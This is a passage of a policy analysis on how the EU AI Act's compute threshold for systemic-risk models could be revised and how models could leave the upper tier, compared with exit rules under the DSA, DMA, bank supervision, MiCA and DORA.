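The most detailed proposal comes from Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, another of the external studies for the Joint Research Centre. They recommend raising the line to 10^26 FLOP because the current one covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They think a compute threshold works best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they advise against using it to track a fixed level of ability, which takes less and less compute to reach.

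Their framework for adjusting the line has three main objectives. The line should cover a chosen number of the largest models, remain suitable until the next review, and produce no more assessments than the regulator can carry out. If the compute of the largest runs grows by a factor g each year and the next review is m months away, the line has to allow for growth by a factor of

g^(m/12).

For six months and fourfold annual growth, this is a factor of two.

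Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the line twice a year, based on how many models it covers, how much recent models have improved, and how much more efficient algorithms have become. Under their proposal, the regulator would raise the line if evaluations keep finding little risk in the models covered. It would also publish the range it expects for future thresholds, so that developers can plan training runs, which take two to six months.

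The objection period in Article 97 makes this schedule difficult. Parliament or the Council can delay a delegated act for six months, so a new line might take effect only when the next review was due. The line would have to allow for about a year of growth, or a factor of four to five at the rates Erben and colleagues use, to remain suitable until another act could replace it. If growth turned out slower, the line would exclude models it was meant to cover.

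Regular reviews also let companies time their training runs or disclosures to influence the result. Erben and colleagues therefore lean towards ongoing assessment by a permanent body with its own technical staff, which could react to a breakthrough without waiting for the next review. This body could advise the Commission continuously, but each change to the threshold would still have to go through Article 97.

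The argument from limited capacity depends on the number of models, which was very uncertain in 2025. Erben and colleagues' own projections for August 2025 to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007 models above 10^25 FLOP. The number of known models has so far been much closer to the low end.

The Omnibus also requires that the AI Office have "adequate resources", though only within the normal budget procedure. But it made the Office solely responsible for supervising many AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, so a larger budget may not leave many more people free to supervise models.

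### Who enters and leaves under each design

The effect of each proposal is easier to see on one set of models. The table compares the present line with four alternatives as of December 2026:

- a fixed line at 10^26 FLOP;
- a relative line at a tenth of the largest known training run, which is just under 10^26 FLOP if GPT-6 Astra is the largest;
- a capability test that a model passes if it is within 10 points of the record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index;
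- a combination, in which a model needs more than 10^25 FLOP and also has to pass the capability test.

Three of the seven models are hypothetical. The small specialist in efficiency scores 166, the modest newcomer 150 and the efficient leader 172. The table leaves out rebuttals and designations, and is based on the assumption that GPT-6 Astra passes the capability test.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | 10^25 line | 10^26 line | Relative line | Capability test | Combination |
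|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, efficient model (2026) | 8 × 10^24 | Out | Out | Out | In | Out |
| Modest newcomer (2026) | 1.3 × 10^25 | In | Out | Out | Out | Out |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | In | Out | Out | Out | Out |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | In | Out | Out | Out | Out |
| Efficient leader (2026) | 5 × 10^25 | In | Out | Out | In | In |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | In | In | In | Out | Out |
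| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | just under 10^27 | In | In | In | In | In |

A line at 10^26 FLOP would exclude GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B and the newcomer, as its supporters intend. It would still cover Grok 4, which must now be about 19 points behind the record even if it held the record at its release in July 2025. More seriously, it would exclude the hypothetical efficient leader. Most of the Claude models of 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some of them led the field. Only four publicly known models are above 10^26 FLOP, so the higher line may also cover fewer than its target of 10 to 20 models, unless developers have kept many large runs secret.

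A fixed line at 10^26 FLOP would also become outdated. The largest training runs now use roughly 100 times the compute of the present 10^25 line, and if they keep growing threefold a year, they will use roughly 100 times the new one in about two years.

The relative line covers the same models as the 10^26 line today, but only because the largest known training run happens to be close to 10^27 FLOP. Once somebody trains a model with more than 5 × 10^27 FLOP, Grok 4 will fall below the relative line without anyone making a decision about Grok 4. If training compute grows threefold to fivefold a year, a run of that size would be 12 to 18 months away.

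Erben and colleagues warn that setting the line relative to the largest training run to date makes planning harder for developers. The problem is smaller than it sounds, because such a line can only rise. A competitor's larger run may mean that a company has prepared for duties that no longer apply, but it can't push a company that planned to stay below the line above it.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. The Commission learns the compute of large runs from notifications, but if it published a line set at exactly a tenth of the largest run, anyone could calculate that run's size. If it used only public figures, a leading developer could influence the line by choosing what to disclose. Erben and colleagues mention a more robust version that follows the overall growth trend of frontier models, which would reveal less about any one company.

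### Whether better algorithms call for a lower line

Better algorithms, one of the two examples in Article 51(3), seem to call for a lower line.

Suppose the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. To keep covering every model at the level that took 10^25 FLOP in August 2024, the line would have to be at

10^25 / 3^2.3 ≈ 8 × 10^23 FLOP

by December 2026. This is less than a tenth of the present figure and would bring in a large number of old and small models. Erben and colleagues therefore treat a lower line as a last resort. If it became unavoidable, they suggest adding a condition on when a model was developed, so that the change would not sweep in older systems.

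The argument for such a low line depends on reading "high-impact capabilities" as a fixed level of ability, a reading the Commission rejects. In a questions-and-answers document, the Commission also says that updates are meant to ensure that the threshold "continues to single out the most advanced models". If the aim is to follow the frontier, the ability of a 2024 model is no longer the right measure.

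Better algorithms still weaken the case for raising the line to 10^26. A threshold has to be below the training compute of the most efficient leading model to include every model at the frontier, however large the largest run is. When Erben and colleagues wrote their study, they believed that training compute was growing faster than algorithms were improving. They named two developments that would undermine their approach: a shift to later stages of training that use little compute but greatly improve existing models, and efficiency gains that outpace the growth in compute. They saw no sign of the first and considered the second more pressing. Given the efficient frontier models of 2026, at least one of these developments now seems to be a practical concern.

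A regulator can't easily tell how fast algorithms are improving, because the necessary experiments at frontier scale are extremely expensive. Erben and colleagues ask whether enforcement authorities could fund experiments that remove one improvement at a time to measure its effect. Until such experiments are done, a large increase in the threshold would be based on a guess about how little compute a leading model needs.

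### The case for testing capabilities instead

A company with a large but unremarkable model has good reason to prefer a capability test, which shows more directly than training compute whether the model matches the best ones. A compute line can also penalize a developer for inefficient training, while a competitor with better methods and a stronger model stays below it. In the table, the newcomer has systemic-risk status today and the small, efficient model does not, although the small model scores 16 points higher.

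Compute has advantages beyond being known before training. Erben and colleagues point out that outsiders can check it without seeing how a model works, in principle even through cloud providers' records. It also tracks cost, so the duties fall mainly on companies that can afford them. A pure capability test would require testing many small models to find the few strong ones.

The combination avoids most of this testing by using compute as a filter. Its weakness is that small, efficient models fall below the compute line, so no one has to test them. Erben and colleagues point out that the Commission could still designate such a model individually, and argue that the line therefore need not be perfect.

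Article 51(3) may not allow the Commission to introduce the combination in full. Adding a benchmark to the indicators in Article 51(1)(a) would give the Commission another way to bring models into the upper tier, but the presumption above 10^25 FLOP would remain. The Commission could get nearly the same result without a delegated act by publishing guidelines that set a score below which it will normally accept a rebuttal. If it also accepted such evidence after notification, models that have since fallen behind the frontier could lose their systemic-risk status too.

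This seems better than moving the line to 10^26. Providers would still have to report models that turn out to be ordinary, and the AI Office would have to check their scores. But including an ordinary model by mistake would only create some paperwork, while setting the line too high could exempt one of the world's most capable models from the required risk assessment.

### Two American rules

The United States briefly had a rule that took account of models falling behind. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which restricted exports of advanced chips and some AI models' weights. The controls on weights covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, except those less powerful than the best open-weight model. The department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the framework, just before most of its requirements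 were due to take effect.

Under this design, a closed model could leave the controlled group because another company published the weights of a better one. The rationale was that restricting a model's export achieves little if anyone can download a stronger one. That reasoning supports the similar exemption from weight security in the EU's code of practice, but it does not extend to risks that come from a model's wide use. Among the models in the table, the exclusion would exempt Grok 4 once an open-weight model surpassed it, but the efficient leader would remain outside the rule because of its low compute.

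California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) also uses a line of 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Its most extensive duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to review these definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to recommend any changes to the legislature. The department must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can verify it.

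California reviews its threshold on a fixed timetable, which the EU lacks, but the department can't change the number as the European Commission can. A yearly review would suit the EU better than the twice-yearly one that Erben and colleagues propose, because it would leave time for the objection period. California's review would not help an individual model that is above the line but far behind the frontier, because the law has no procedure for such a model.

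### What a higher line does to models already classified

If a delegated act raised the line to 10^26 FLOP on 1 July 2027 and included no rules about existing models, the presumption would stop applying that day to models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, including those that providers had already notified. This is because a new rule in EU law normally applies immediately to the future effects of situations that arose under the old one.

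The capability test in Article 51(1)(a) would remain. A model below the new line would still have systemic-risk status if it had high-impact capabilities, but the provider would no longer have to prove that it did not. If the Commission wanted to enforce the extra duties, it would have to show that the model matched the most advanced ones. The consequences would differ from model to model:

- Llama 3.1 405B almost certainly lacks high-impact capabilities by now, so Meta would have no extra duties for it. If the change came before August 2027, Meta would never have to notify the Commission about the model.
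- A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP that matched the frontier at its notification in late 2025 would lose its status on the rolling reading but keep it on the notification reading.
- The efficient leader would keep its status on either reading. Other companies with similar new models might never notify them, because the guidelines treat compute as the only trigger for notification.

Raising the line would help providers of overtaken models most if the Commission also adopted the rolling reading. Otherwise, a provider could still be unsure whether its duties had ended, even if the presumption no longer applied to its model.

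If the Commission rejected a provider's rebuttal only because it did not disprove the presumption, the decision would lose its basis when the presumption stopped applying. If the Commission found that the model matched the best models, that finding could still support systemic-risk status. Providers with a pending rebuttal would no longer need a decision about the future, but might still want one about the months before the change.

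Designated models would keep their status if the line rose, because that status rests on an individual Commission decision. A provider could cite the higher line as a new reason in a request for reassessment, particularly if the Commission had relied mainly on compute when it designated the model. A higher line would not excuse past breaches, so a company that should have notified the Commission about a model in 2026 could still be fined for failing to do so.

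### Transitional rules

The Commission could settle much of this in the delegated act itself. The simplest rule would apply the new line to all models from a certain date, including those already notified. Applying it only to new models would be easier to administer, but would keep the extra duties on the older models that have fallen furthest behind.

Another option is to give the Commission a short period to object. For example, the act moving the line could take effect after three months, during which the AI Office would check the models between the old line and the new one. If the Commission considered a model still among the most advanced, it would tell the provider and designate the model if necessary. All other providers would know on the final day that their extra duties had ended. About 40 people could probably manage this, because benchmark results would quickly rule out most of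 the older models.

Article 51(3) lets the Commission amend thresholds and add indicators through delegated acts, and this normally includes setting a start date for a new threshold. A delegated act that also created a completely new procedure for ending systemic-risk status would be easier to challenge in court. The Commission could instead put the practical steps in its guidelines or ask Parliament and the Council to amend Article 52.

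A lower line would require more protection for providers, since models could acquire the extra duties years after launch. Article 111 already contains possible templates. It gives providers of older general-purpose models two extra years to comply, and it exempts most older high-risk systems until their design changes significantly. The Omnibus added a shorter extension, giving providers of older systems that generate synthetic content four months to comply with a duty to mark that content.

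If the Commission lowered the line, an exemption like the one for high-risk systems would work best for the older models it newly covered. These models would stay outside the upper tier unless their providers substantially improved them, while the lower line would apply to new models from the start. The Commission could then lower the line as algorithms improved without bringing back every former frontier model that had lost its systemic-risk status.

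## Stripchat and Facebook Marketplace

The European Commission has not publicly ended the systemic-risk status of any AI model, but in spring 2025 it ended comparable designations of two online platforms. It removed Facebook Marketplace from the list of gatekeeper services under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) and, a month later, ended the adult video site Stripchat's status as a "very large online platform" under the Digital Services Act (DSA). Under both laws, designation depends mainly on a service's number of users, which can fall.

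### The DSA's line of 45 million users

The DSA's upper tier is for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Their extra duties resemble those for systemic-risk models. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) lists assessing and mitigating systemic risks, undergoing independent audits, giving researchers access to data and paying an annual supervisory fee. Under Article 33, these duties apply only after the Commission designates the service, whereas an AI model acquires its duties just by crossing the FLOP line.

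The line represents 10% of the EU's population, according to *DSA* (2025), a Court of Justice of the European Union press release on Amazon's challenge to its designation. The Commission must adjust the figure once the population differs by at least 5% from its 2020 level of about 447 million. At about 470 million people, the line would move to 47 million users. The AI Act sets no similar condition for adjusting its compute line.

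Counting users is difficult. Platforms publish their averages every six months, but the Commission can also use other information. Technius, the Cypriot company behind Stripchat, put its average at 31.8 million users, while the Commission put it at about 62 million, according to Punto Informatico's *Stripchat deve rispettare il DSA*. The Commission considered the company's figure artificially low because it excluded "bounce" visits, in which people leave a site almost at once. It designated Stripchat on 20 December 2023.

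The online retailer Zalando disputes its user count for a different reason. The European Commission's list of designated services shows 74.5 million monthly users for Zalando in total, but only 26.8 million for third-party content. Zalando would be well below the threshold if only the second figure counted. It lost its court challenge in September 2025 and has appealed.

### How Stripchat's designation ended

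Under Article 33(5), the Commission "shall terminate" a designation if the service stays below 45 million users for an uninterrupted year. The Commission has to examine the user numbers, but it can't keep the designation if that condition is met. The provider doesn't need to request termination, although Stripchat did.

The European Commission granted the request on 27 May 2025 and announced the decision in *Commission opens investigations to safeguard minors from pornographic content* (2025). The extra duties continued for four more months, until about 27 September 2025. These duties also start four months after designation, so they had applied since late April 2024.

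For the year to be complete by 27 May 2025, Stripchat must have been below the line since late May 2024 at the latest. It had the extra duties for about 17 months, and for roughly 16 of those it had too few users to qualify. Under the rule, a platform keeps the duties for at least 16 months after its numbers fall below the line, even if the Commission decides on the day the year ends.

The waiting period keeps a service near the line from moving in and out of the upper tier with each new count. Several services are that close, including the adult site XNXX, with 45 million users on the Commission's list, and the gaming platform Roblox, with 46.6 million.

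Stripchat must still meet the DSA's general duties, including the duty to protect minors, but the Cyprus Radiotelevision Authority now supervises it. If an AI model lost systemic-risk status, its provider would also keep the basic duties. The AI Office would remain the supervisor because it oversees both tiers of general-purpose models, so the exit would reduce the Office's work without passing any of it to a national authority.

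### The investigation into Stripchat's earlier conduct

The Commission opened formal proceedings against Stripchat and three other adult sites on the day it ended the designation. It suspected that they had failed to keep children away from pornography, partly because they lacked effective age checks. It had already sent Stripchat requests for information in June and October 2024.

The proceedings continued after the extra duties ended. On 26 March 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that none of the four sites had adequately identified and assessed the risks to minors, according to SCL's *European Commission preliminarily finds Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos in breach* (2026). The DSA requires such risk assessments only from designated services, so this part of the case concerns a duty that Stripchat no longer has. The Commission could still impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide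 annual turnover in a final decision. Its list, last updated on 6 November 2026, contains no final decision.

In February 2026, Technius also challenged the supervisory fee that the Commission had set for Stripchat on 26 November 2025, two months after the extra duties had ended, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Technius filed lawsuit over supervisory fee applicable to Stripchat*.

Meanwhile, the company kept up its lawsuit against the original designation, arguing that new user data showed Stripchat should never have been in the upper tier (Brandstätter, 2025, *Stripchat urges EU court to annul 2023 DSA designation*). On 14 October 2026, the General Court rejected the challenge and accepted the Commission's way of counting, though it found that Technius still had an interest in the case after the designation had ended, as the headnote in InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24.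 Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026) indicates. The judgment confirms that Stripchat properly had the extra duties while the designation lasted, but it doesn't bring them back, contrary to what Punto Informatico suggests.

Likewise, the Commission could still fine an AI provider for breaches it committed before its model lost systemic-risk status, so the provider would have good reason to contest that earlier status in court.

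### Why the Commission designated Marketplace

The DMA's presumption of gatekeeper status requires at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, according to PPC Land's *EU court kills Meta's Marketplace gatekeeper status but keeps Messenger* (2026). A lasting designation also depends partly on whether the service has passed both thresholds in each of the last three financial years.

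The Commission designated Marketplace on these grounds on 5 September 2023, along with several other Meta services. The number of business users was difficult to establish because many people use Marketplace to sell used goods to neighbors. The service belongs to the relevant DMA category only if it lets businesses offer goods or services to consumers.

Five weeks earlier, on 31 July 2023, Meta had limited how many listings each user could publish. This removed the criterion the Commission had been using to distinguish business sellers from private ones. The Commission designated Marketplace anyway, relying on data from the three preceding years.

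Because of the designation, Meta had to offer Marketplace to people who did not want to use it together with Facebook, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Meta’s Second DMA Compliance Workshop*.

### Meta's request to end the designation

On 5 March 2024, in the week the gatekeeper duties began to apply, Meta asked the Commission to reconsider. Hirst (2025), citing the Commission's published decision, reported that Meta had removed more than 150,000 EU sellers from Marketplace shortly before. Meta also stepped up enforcement against business sales and kept monitoring them, according to SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act*. The Commission concluded that Marketplace had fewer than 10,000 business users in 2024.

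The Commission ended Marketplace's designation on 23 April 2025 (European Commission, *Gatekeepers Portal*). This was the first time it had removed a DMA designation, according to *Meta's Marketplace to drop off EU list of 'gatekeeper' services* (Crofts and Hirst, 2025). Meta had waited more than 13 months for the decision. Much of the delay was probably because the threshold counts business users over a whole year, so the Commission could not have a complete figure for 2024 until that year was over.

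Article 4 of the DMA provides two ways to reach such a decision. Under the first paragraph, the Commission "may" reconsider, amend or repeal a designation at any time, on request or on its own initiative. It can do so only if there has been a "substantial change" in the facts behind the designation, or if the information in the original case was incomplete, incorrect or misleading. Meta used this route and relied on changed facts.

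Under the second paragraph, the Commission must review every gatekeeper at least once every three years, whether or not the company asks. If the Commission finds that the facts behind a designation have changed, it must adopt a decision to confirm, amend or repeal that designation. The company's duties continue during the review. The first review of the gatekeepers designated in September 2023 was due by September 2026.

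With two routes, a company with fresh evidence doesn't have to wait for the next scheduled review, and a company that never files a request still gets reviewed. Neither route guarantees an exit, because falling below 10,000 business users removes only the presumption. The Commission can still designate a service below the thresholds after a market investigation, whereas designation under the DSA depends on the user number itself.

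### Leaving by changing the service

Meta changed Marketplace until it no longer met the threshold, rather than waiting for businesses to lose interest. The DMA is meant to protect businesses that depend on a gatekeeper, and few businesses now sell on Marketplace, so this may be a good result under the DMA. It is less good for the removed sellers, who lost a place to find customers.

The Commission also has to make sure that a change is real and will last. In the Stripchat case, the campaign group ARTICLE 19 argued in *EU Court of Justice* that the Commission must thoroughly investigate any attempt to avoid designation. Meta's continued monitoring probably helped it on this point, because removing sellers once would not have stopped them from returning under new accounts.

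Meta removed business sellers, but the provider of a classified AI model has no equivalent option, because restricting access to the model or adding filters doesn't reduce its training compute.

### The judgment on the original designation

Meta had also gone to court in November 2023. The General Court heard the case on 3 June 2025, six weeks after the Commission had ended Marketplace's designation, and ruled on 3 June 2026. It annulled the designation of Marketplace and upheld that of Messenger, Meta's chat service. The Commission called the effect "limited" because Marketplace was already off the list, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission expects “limited” impact following cancellation of Meta’s designation as gatekeeper* (2026).

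The judgment's reasoning matters more for AI models than its result. According to *Digital Markets Act* (2026), a press release on the judgment from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the legality of a decision depends on the facts at the time the institution adopts it. The Commission was therefore wrong to rely only on data from the previous three years and ignore Meta's change of July 2023. It had also failed to explain how that change affected its conclusion.

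This reasoning could help an AI company whose rebuttal is still pending, although the guidelines fix the comparison at the date of notification. If a company notifies a model in December 2026 and the Commission decides in December 2027, the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index may have risen by 14 points in between. The company could cite the Marketplace judgment to argue that the Commission cannot ignore a year of known progress.

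The Commission could reply that the two cases are different. Meta had changed its own service in a way that affected whether Marketplace belonged to the regulated category. An AI model falls behind because its competitors improve while it stays the same, and whether their progress matters depends on how one reads the definition of high-impact capabilities. The argument would at least require the Commission to explain in its decision why it considers later progress irrelevant.

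### User numbers and training compute

The table compares how services can lose their designation under the two platform laws with the position of an AI model classified because of its training compute.

| Question | DSA | DMA | AI Act, model above 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the process? | The Commission, with or without a request | The company or the Commission at any time; the Commission at least every three years | The provider, but only with its notification |
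| What evidence counts? | Average monthly users | Changed facts, or errors in the original information | The model's capabilities compared with the best |
| How long must the provider wait? | One year below the line, plus the time to decide | No minimum, but no deadline for a requested decision | No procedure after notification |
| Does the Commission have a choice? | No, once the year is complete | Yes on a request; scheduled reviews are mandatory | It must decide on a rebuttal, but no rule covers later requests |
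| When do the extra duties end? | Four months after the Commission notifies its decision | When the repeal takes effect | When the Commission accepts the rebuttal |

The platform laws can offer these exits because they count users over a recent period. Someone who stopped visiting Stripchat in 2024 is not an active user in 2025. A model's training compute never falls, so if the AI Act copied Article 33(5) and ended a model's status after a year below 10^25 FLOP, no model that had crossed the line would qualify for the exit.

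A classified model that stays on the market can therefore leave the upper tier only if the Commission accepts that it no longer matches the most advanced models, or if the EU changes the rule, for example by raising the line. A designated model can also be reassessed under Article 52(5).

The DSA's approach would still work for AI if the count of users were replaced by a comparison with the frontier. For example, the Commission could have to end a model's status after an uninterrupted year more than 10 points behind the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the record rises by 14 points a year, a model that matches it at launch would fall 10 points behind after about 8.6 months. Adding the year and a four-month notice period gives

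8.6 + 12 + 4 = 24.6 months,

so the extra duties would end about two years after launch.

A full year may be longer than necessary for AI models. A website's traffic can recover within weeks, but a model far behind the frontier rarely catches up unless its provider improves it. Six months would probably be enough, with a new assessment if the provider retrains the model or gives it important new tools.

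A review every three years, as in the DMA, would be too slow as the only way for a model to lose systemic-risk status. A model launched at the frontier just after one review would be about 42 points behind it by the next. The review would be more useful as a backup for models whose providers never ask to have the status removed, provided the Commission had enough staff to carry out the reviews.

User numbers would be a poor substitute for capabilities in such a rule. A model that only a few hundred people use could help one of them with a serious cyberattack. Harm from a platform usually depends more on the size of its audience, so a threshold based on users makes more sense in the DSA.

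### ChatGPT's designation

ChatGPT now falls under both approaches because it has many users and runs on large AI models. The Commission designated it as a "very large online search engine" under the DSA on 31 August 2026. According to CADE's *EU classifies ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox as very large online services*, the Commission regards it as a hybrid service because it can search the web as well as generate answers. The extra duties will apply by January 2027.

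The designation is based on ChatGPT's average of 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, which Stanciuc reports for the six months to March 2026. OpenAI had disclosed 120.4 million users of ChatGPT's search feature the previous October, according to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), though the two figures may not cover exactly the same users.

ChatGPT's designation does not depend on the age of its models. OpenAI took GPT-4 out of ChatGPT in April 2025, well before the designation, and can replace the current models without affecting the product's status. To leave the DSA's upper tier, ChatGPT would have to lose about 114 million monthly users, or 72% of the total, and stay below 45 million for a year. The Commission would then have to end the designation, however capable ChatGPT's models were.

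## Scheduled reviews in EU financial law

Stripchat and Meta both asked the Commission to end their designations. Under three regimes in EU financial law, supervisors must review status every year, even if no one asks. These regimes cover banks, crypto-tokens and the technology companies that financial firms depend on. A bank must stay below the criteria for much longer than a token before it can leave the upper tier.

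### How a bank becomes significant

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the "significant" banks of the euro area and of other EU countries that have joined its supervisory system, the Single Supervisory Mechanism (SSM). National authorities supervise the rest. The criteria are in Article 6(4) of the SSM Regulation of 2013, which the ECB's *Legal Framework for Banking Supervision Volume 1* reprints. A bank normally counts as significant if any of these conditions applies:

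- its total assets exceed €30 billion;
- its assets exceed 20% of its country's GDP and are at least €5 billion;
- its national authority considers it important for the domestic economy, and the ECB confirms this after its own assessment;
- it is one of the three most significant banks in its country;
- it has requested or received direct aid from the euro area's rescue funds.

The ECB can also treat a bank as significant if it has subsidiaries in more than one participating country and over 20% of its assets or liabilities are cross-border, according to Banco de España's *The banks supervised by the ECB under the SSM*. It can take over the supervision of any smaller bank at any time if consistency requires it.

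Like the 10^25 FLOP threshold, the €30 billion line is a simple number that allows exceptions. A bank above it can still count as less significant in "particular circumstances", which the Regulation leaves to a separate methodology. This exception resembles a rebuttal under the AI Act, but Article 6(4) of the Regulation does not restrict it to the bank's first assessment.

The ECB checks every bank against the criteria for significance at least once a year. After the 2025 review, there were 112 significant institutions and 2,139 less significant ones, according to the ECB's *Significance Assessment* (2025).

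### Three years below the criteria

A bank can become significant at any time, but it normally loses that status only after three consecutive years without meeting the criteria (The Malta Independent, 2014). The ECB must adopt a decision ending the status of a bank that has met none of the criteria in that time (Better Regulation, *Article 47 Reasons for ending direct supervision by the ECB*, 2014). It must give its reasons, let the bank comment and adopt the decision at least one month before ECB supervision ends (Better Regulation, *Article 46 End of direct supervision by the ECB*, 2014).

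Caisse de Refinancement de l'Habitat (CRH), a French company that raises money for banks' home loans, left ECB supervision in this way. The ECB found that CRH had met none of the criteria for three consecutive calendar years, and the French authority, the ACPR, took over its supervision on 1 January 2022. In the 2025 round, the ECB used figures from 31 December 2024 to decide on changes for 1 January 2026. If the ECB followed the same timetable for CRH, the three years were 2018 to 2020, and CRH stayed under ECB supervision for three years after the first year-end at which it no longer qualified.

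Other banks have left after the same wait. The ECB released SEB AG and Raiffeisen-Holding Niederösterreich-Wien after a "three year observation period" (ECB, 2017), and the Irish bank permanent tsb lost its status for the same reason (ECB, 2018).

If a bank meets one of the criteria for significance again, even for one year, its three-year count restarts. AS LHV Group, an Estonian bank, was partway through its three years when its assets again reached 20% of Estonia's GDP at the end of 2024. It therefore remains significant, according to the ECB (2025), and needs three new years below the criteria.

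A bank can lose significant status faster when its group sells it, because the sale changes its position permanently and leaves little to observe. Banco Europeo de Finanzas was significant only because it belonged to the group of Unicaja, a larger Spanish bank. Unicaja sold it on 28 July 2025, and the Spanish authority took over its supervision on 23 November, less than four months later.

Being among a country's top three banks is the criterion closest to the AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, because a bank can lose that place without shrinking if a competitor grows. Two institutions lost significant status on this ground about a year after the system started, according to the ECB's *Annual assessment of significance brings number of banks directly supervised* (2015). This timing suggests that the three-year wait did not apply to them.

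A bank that drops out of its country's top three may remain under direct ECB supervision. Lithuania's AB Artea bankas dropped out in the 2025 review, but the ECB kept supervising it directly by using its power to take over the supervision of individual banks. The Commission's power to designate a widely used AI model as a systemic-risk model would work in much the same way.

### Why banks have to wait

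A waiting period stops banks near the line from moving back and forth between supervisors. Each move requires a new team to learn how the bank makes its money, how it measures risk and which problems its previous supervisor was pursuing. A long wait also lets the same supervisors follow a problem through to the end, and it makes the line harder to game. A bank could get below €30 billion for one year-end by selling assets in December and buying them back in January, but doing this three years in a row is more expensive and more conspicuous.

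The table shows a hypothetical bank that could be significant only because of its size. It starts as significant, and the supervisor decides its status from each year-end figure. Under both rules, a single figure above €30 billion makes the bank significant again.

| Year | Assets at year-end (€ billion) | Status with a one-year rule | Status with a three-year rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.0 | Significant | Significant |
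| 2 | 29.5 | Less significant | Significant |
| 3 | 30.5 | Significant | Significant |
| 4 | 29.0 | Less significant | Significant |
| 5 | 29.6 | Less significant | Significant |
| 6 | 30.2 | Significant | Significant |
| 7 | 29.4 | Less significant | Significant |
| 8 | 28.8 | Less significant | Significant |
| 9 | 28.5 | Less significant | Less significant |

The bank changes supervisor five times under a one-year rule but only once under a three-year rule. The drawback of the three-year rule is that the bank stays in the upper tier despite five year-end figures below the line. This hardly matters for a bank with €29 billion in assets, which is about as important as one with €31 billion.

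The three-year rule makes less sense for a bank that shrinks from €31 billion to €15 billion and stays there. It is in no danger of crossing the line again soon, yet it has to wait two years longer than it would under a one-year rule.

### Crypto-tokens

The Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) has an upper tier for tokens designed to keep a stable value. E-money tokens follow one official currency, such as the dollar, and asset-referenced tokens follow other assets or a mix of currencies. The European Banking Authority (EBA) classifies a token as "significant" if it meets at least three of seven criteria. Article 43, in the rulebook of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), gives figures for three of them:

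- more than 10 million holders;
- more than €5 billion in issued value, market capitalization or reserves;
- on average, more than 2.5 million transactions worth over €500 million in total per day.

The other criteria concern the token's international use, its links with the financial system, the issuer's other crypto business, and whether the issuer is a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act. An issuer that stopped being a gatekeeper would also meet one fewer of the criteria for this status.

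A token cannot stay in the upper tier by meeting a single criterion. Even one with 20 million holders loses its place there if it meets only one other criterion. The AI Act has no such rule for designated models.

MiCA's waiting period applies before a token is classified as significant. A new token can qualify on the first data that the national authority sends to the EBA, but an established one must meet three criteria in at least two consecutive reports, which arrive at least twice a year. The EBA then "shall annually reassess" each significant token. Article 56 applies the same procedure to e-money tokens. The procedure doesn't require a token to stay below the criteria for a minimum time before losing its status. On a literal reading, one report in which a token meets fewer than three criteria breaks the run of two, so the token could lose its status at the next annual review.

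The exit also has deadlines. The EBA sends a draft decision to the issuer and the authorities involved, who have 20 working days to comment. It must make its final decision within 60 working days of sending the draft, and the national authority takes back its tasks within another 20. The whole process can take up to 80 working days, or about 16 weeks.

Only the entry procedure has been tested so far. On 14 October 2026, the EBA announced that USDC, a dollar token from the American company Circle, was the first of 45 e-money tokens under MiCA to be classified as significant, according to EconoTimes' *Circle's EU USD Coin (USDC) Issuer Faces 60% Bank Deposit Rule* (2026). Circle's French subsidiary must now keep bank deposits worth at least 60% of the USDC it issues in Europe, up from 30%, and have its reserves audited every six months.

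The handover took effect on 12 November (Coinlabs' *Circle, la vigilanza sulle riserve USDC passa all’EBA* (2026)), but it was only partial. The EBA now supervises the subsidiary's capital, reserves, liquidity and recovery plans, while the ACPR keeps matters such as governance, outsourcing and conflicts of interest (Banken.nl's *EBA classificeert USDC als eerste significante e-money token in EU* (2026)). If USDC later stopped qualifying as significant, the ACPR would take its tasks back from an authority it had been sharing the work with. Continuity would then be less of a problem than when a bank moves from one supervisor to another, which may be one reason why MiCA doesn't need a long wait.

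### Technology suppliers

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) extends EU oversight to technology suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. The EBA, ESMA and their counterpart for insurance and pensions jointly designate these suppliers as "critical".

Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) lists four criteria for designation under Article 31 of DORA: how badly a large failure of the supplier would affect financial services, how important its customers are, how much they rely on it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the data come from registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts. A supplier therefore can't avoid designation by understating its own importance.

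The first list, published on 18 November 2025, has 19 companies. According to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*, it includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, along with data center operators, telecoms companies and financial technology specialists. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* also names Deutsche Telekom, Oracle and SAP.

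As PwC Legal notes, the list is based on Article 31(9), which requires the authorities to update it every year. Article 31 has no equivalent of the three-year rule for banks, so a supplier that no longer meets the criteria can leave the list at the next update.

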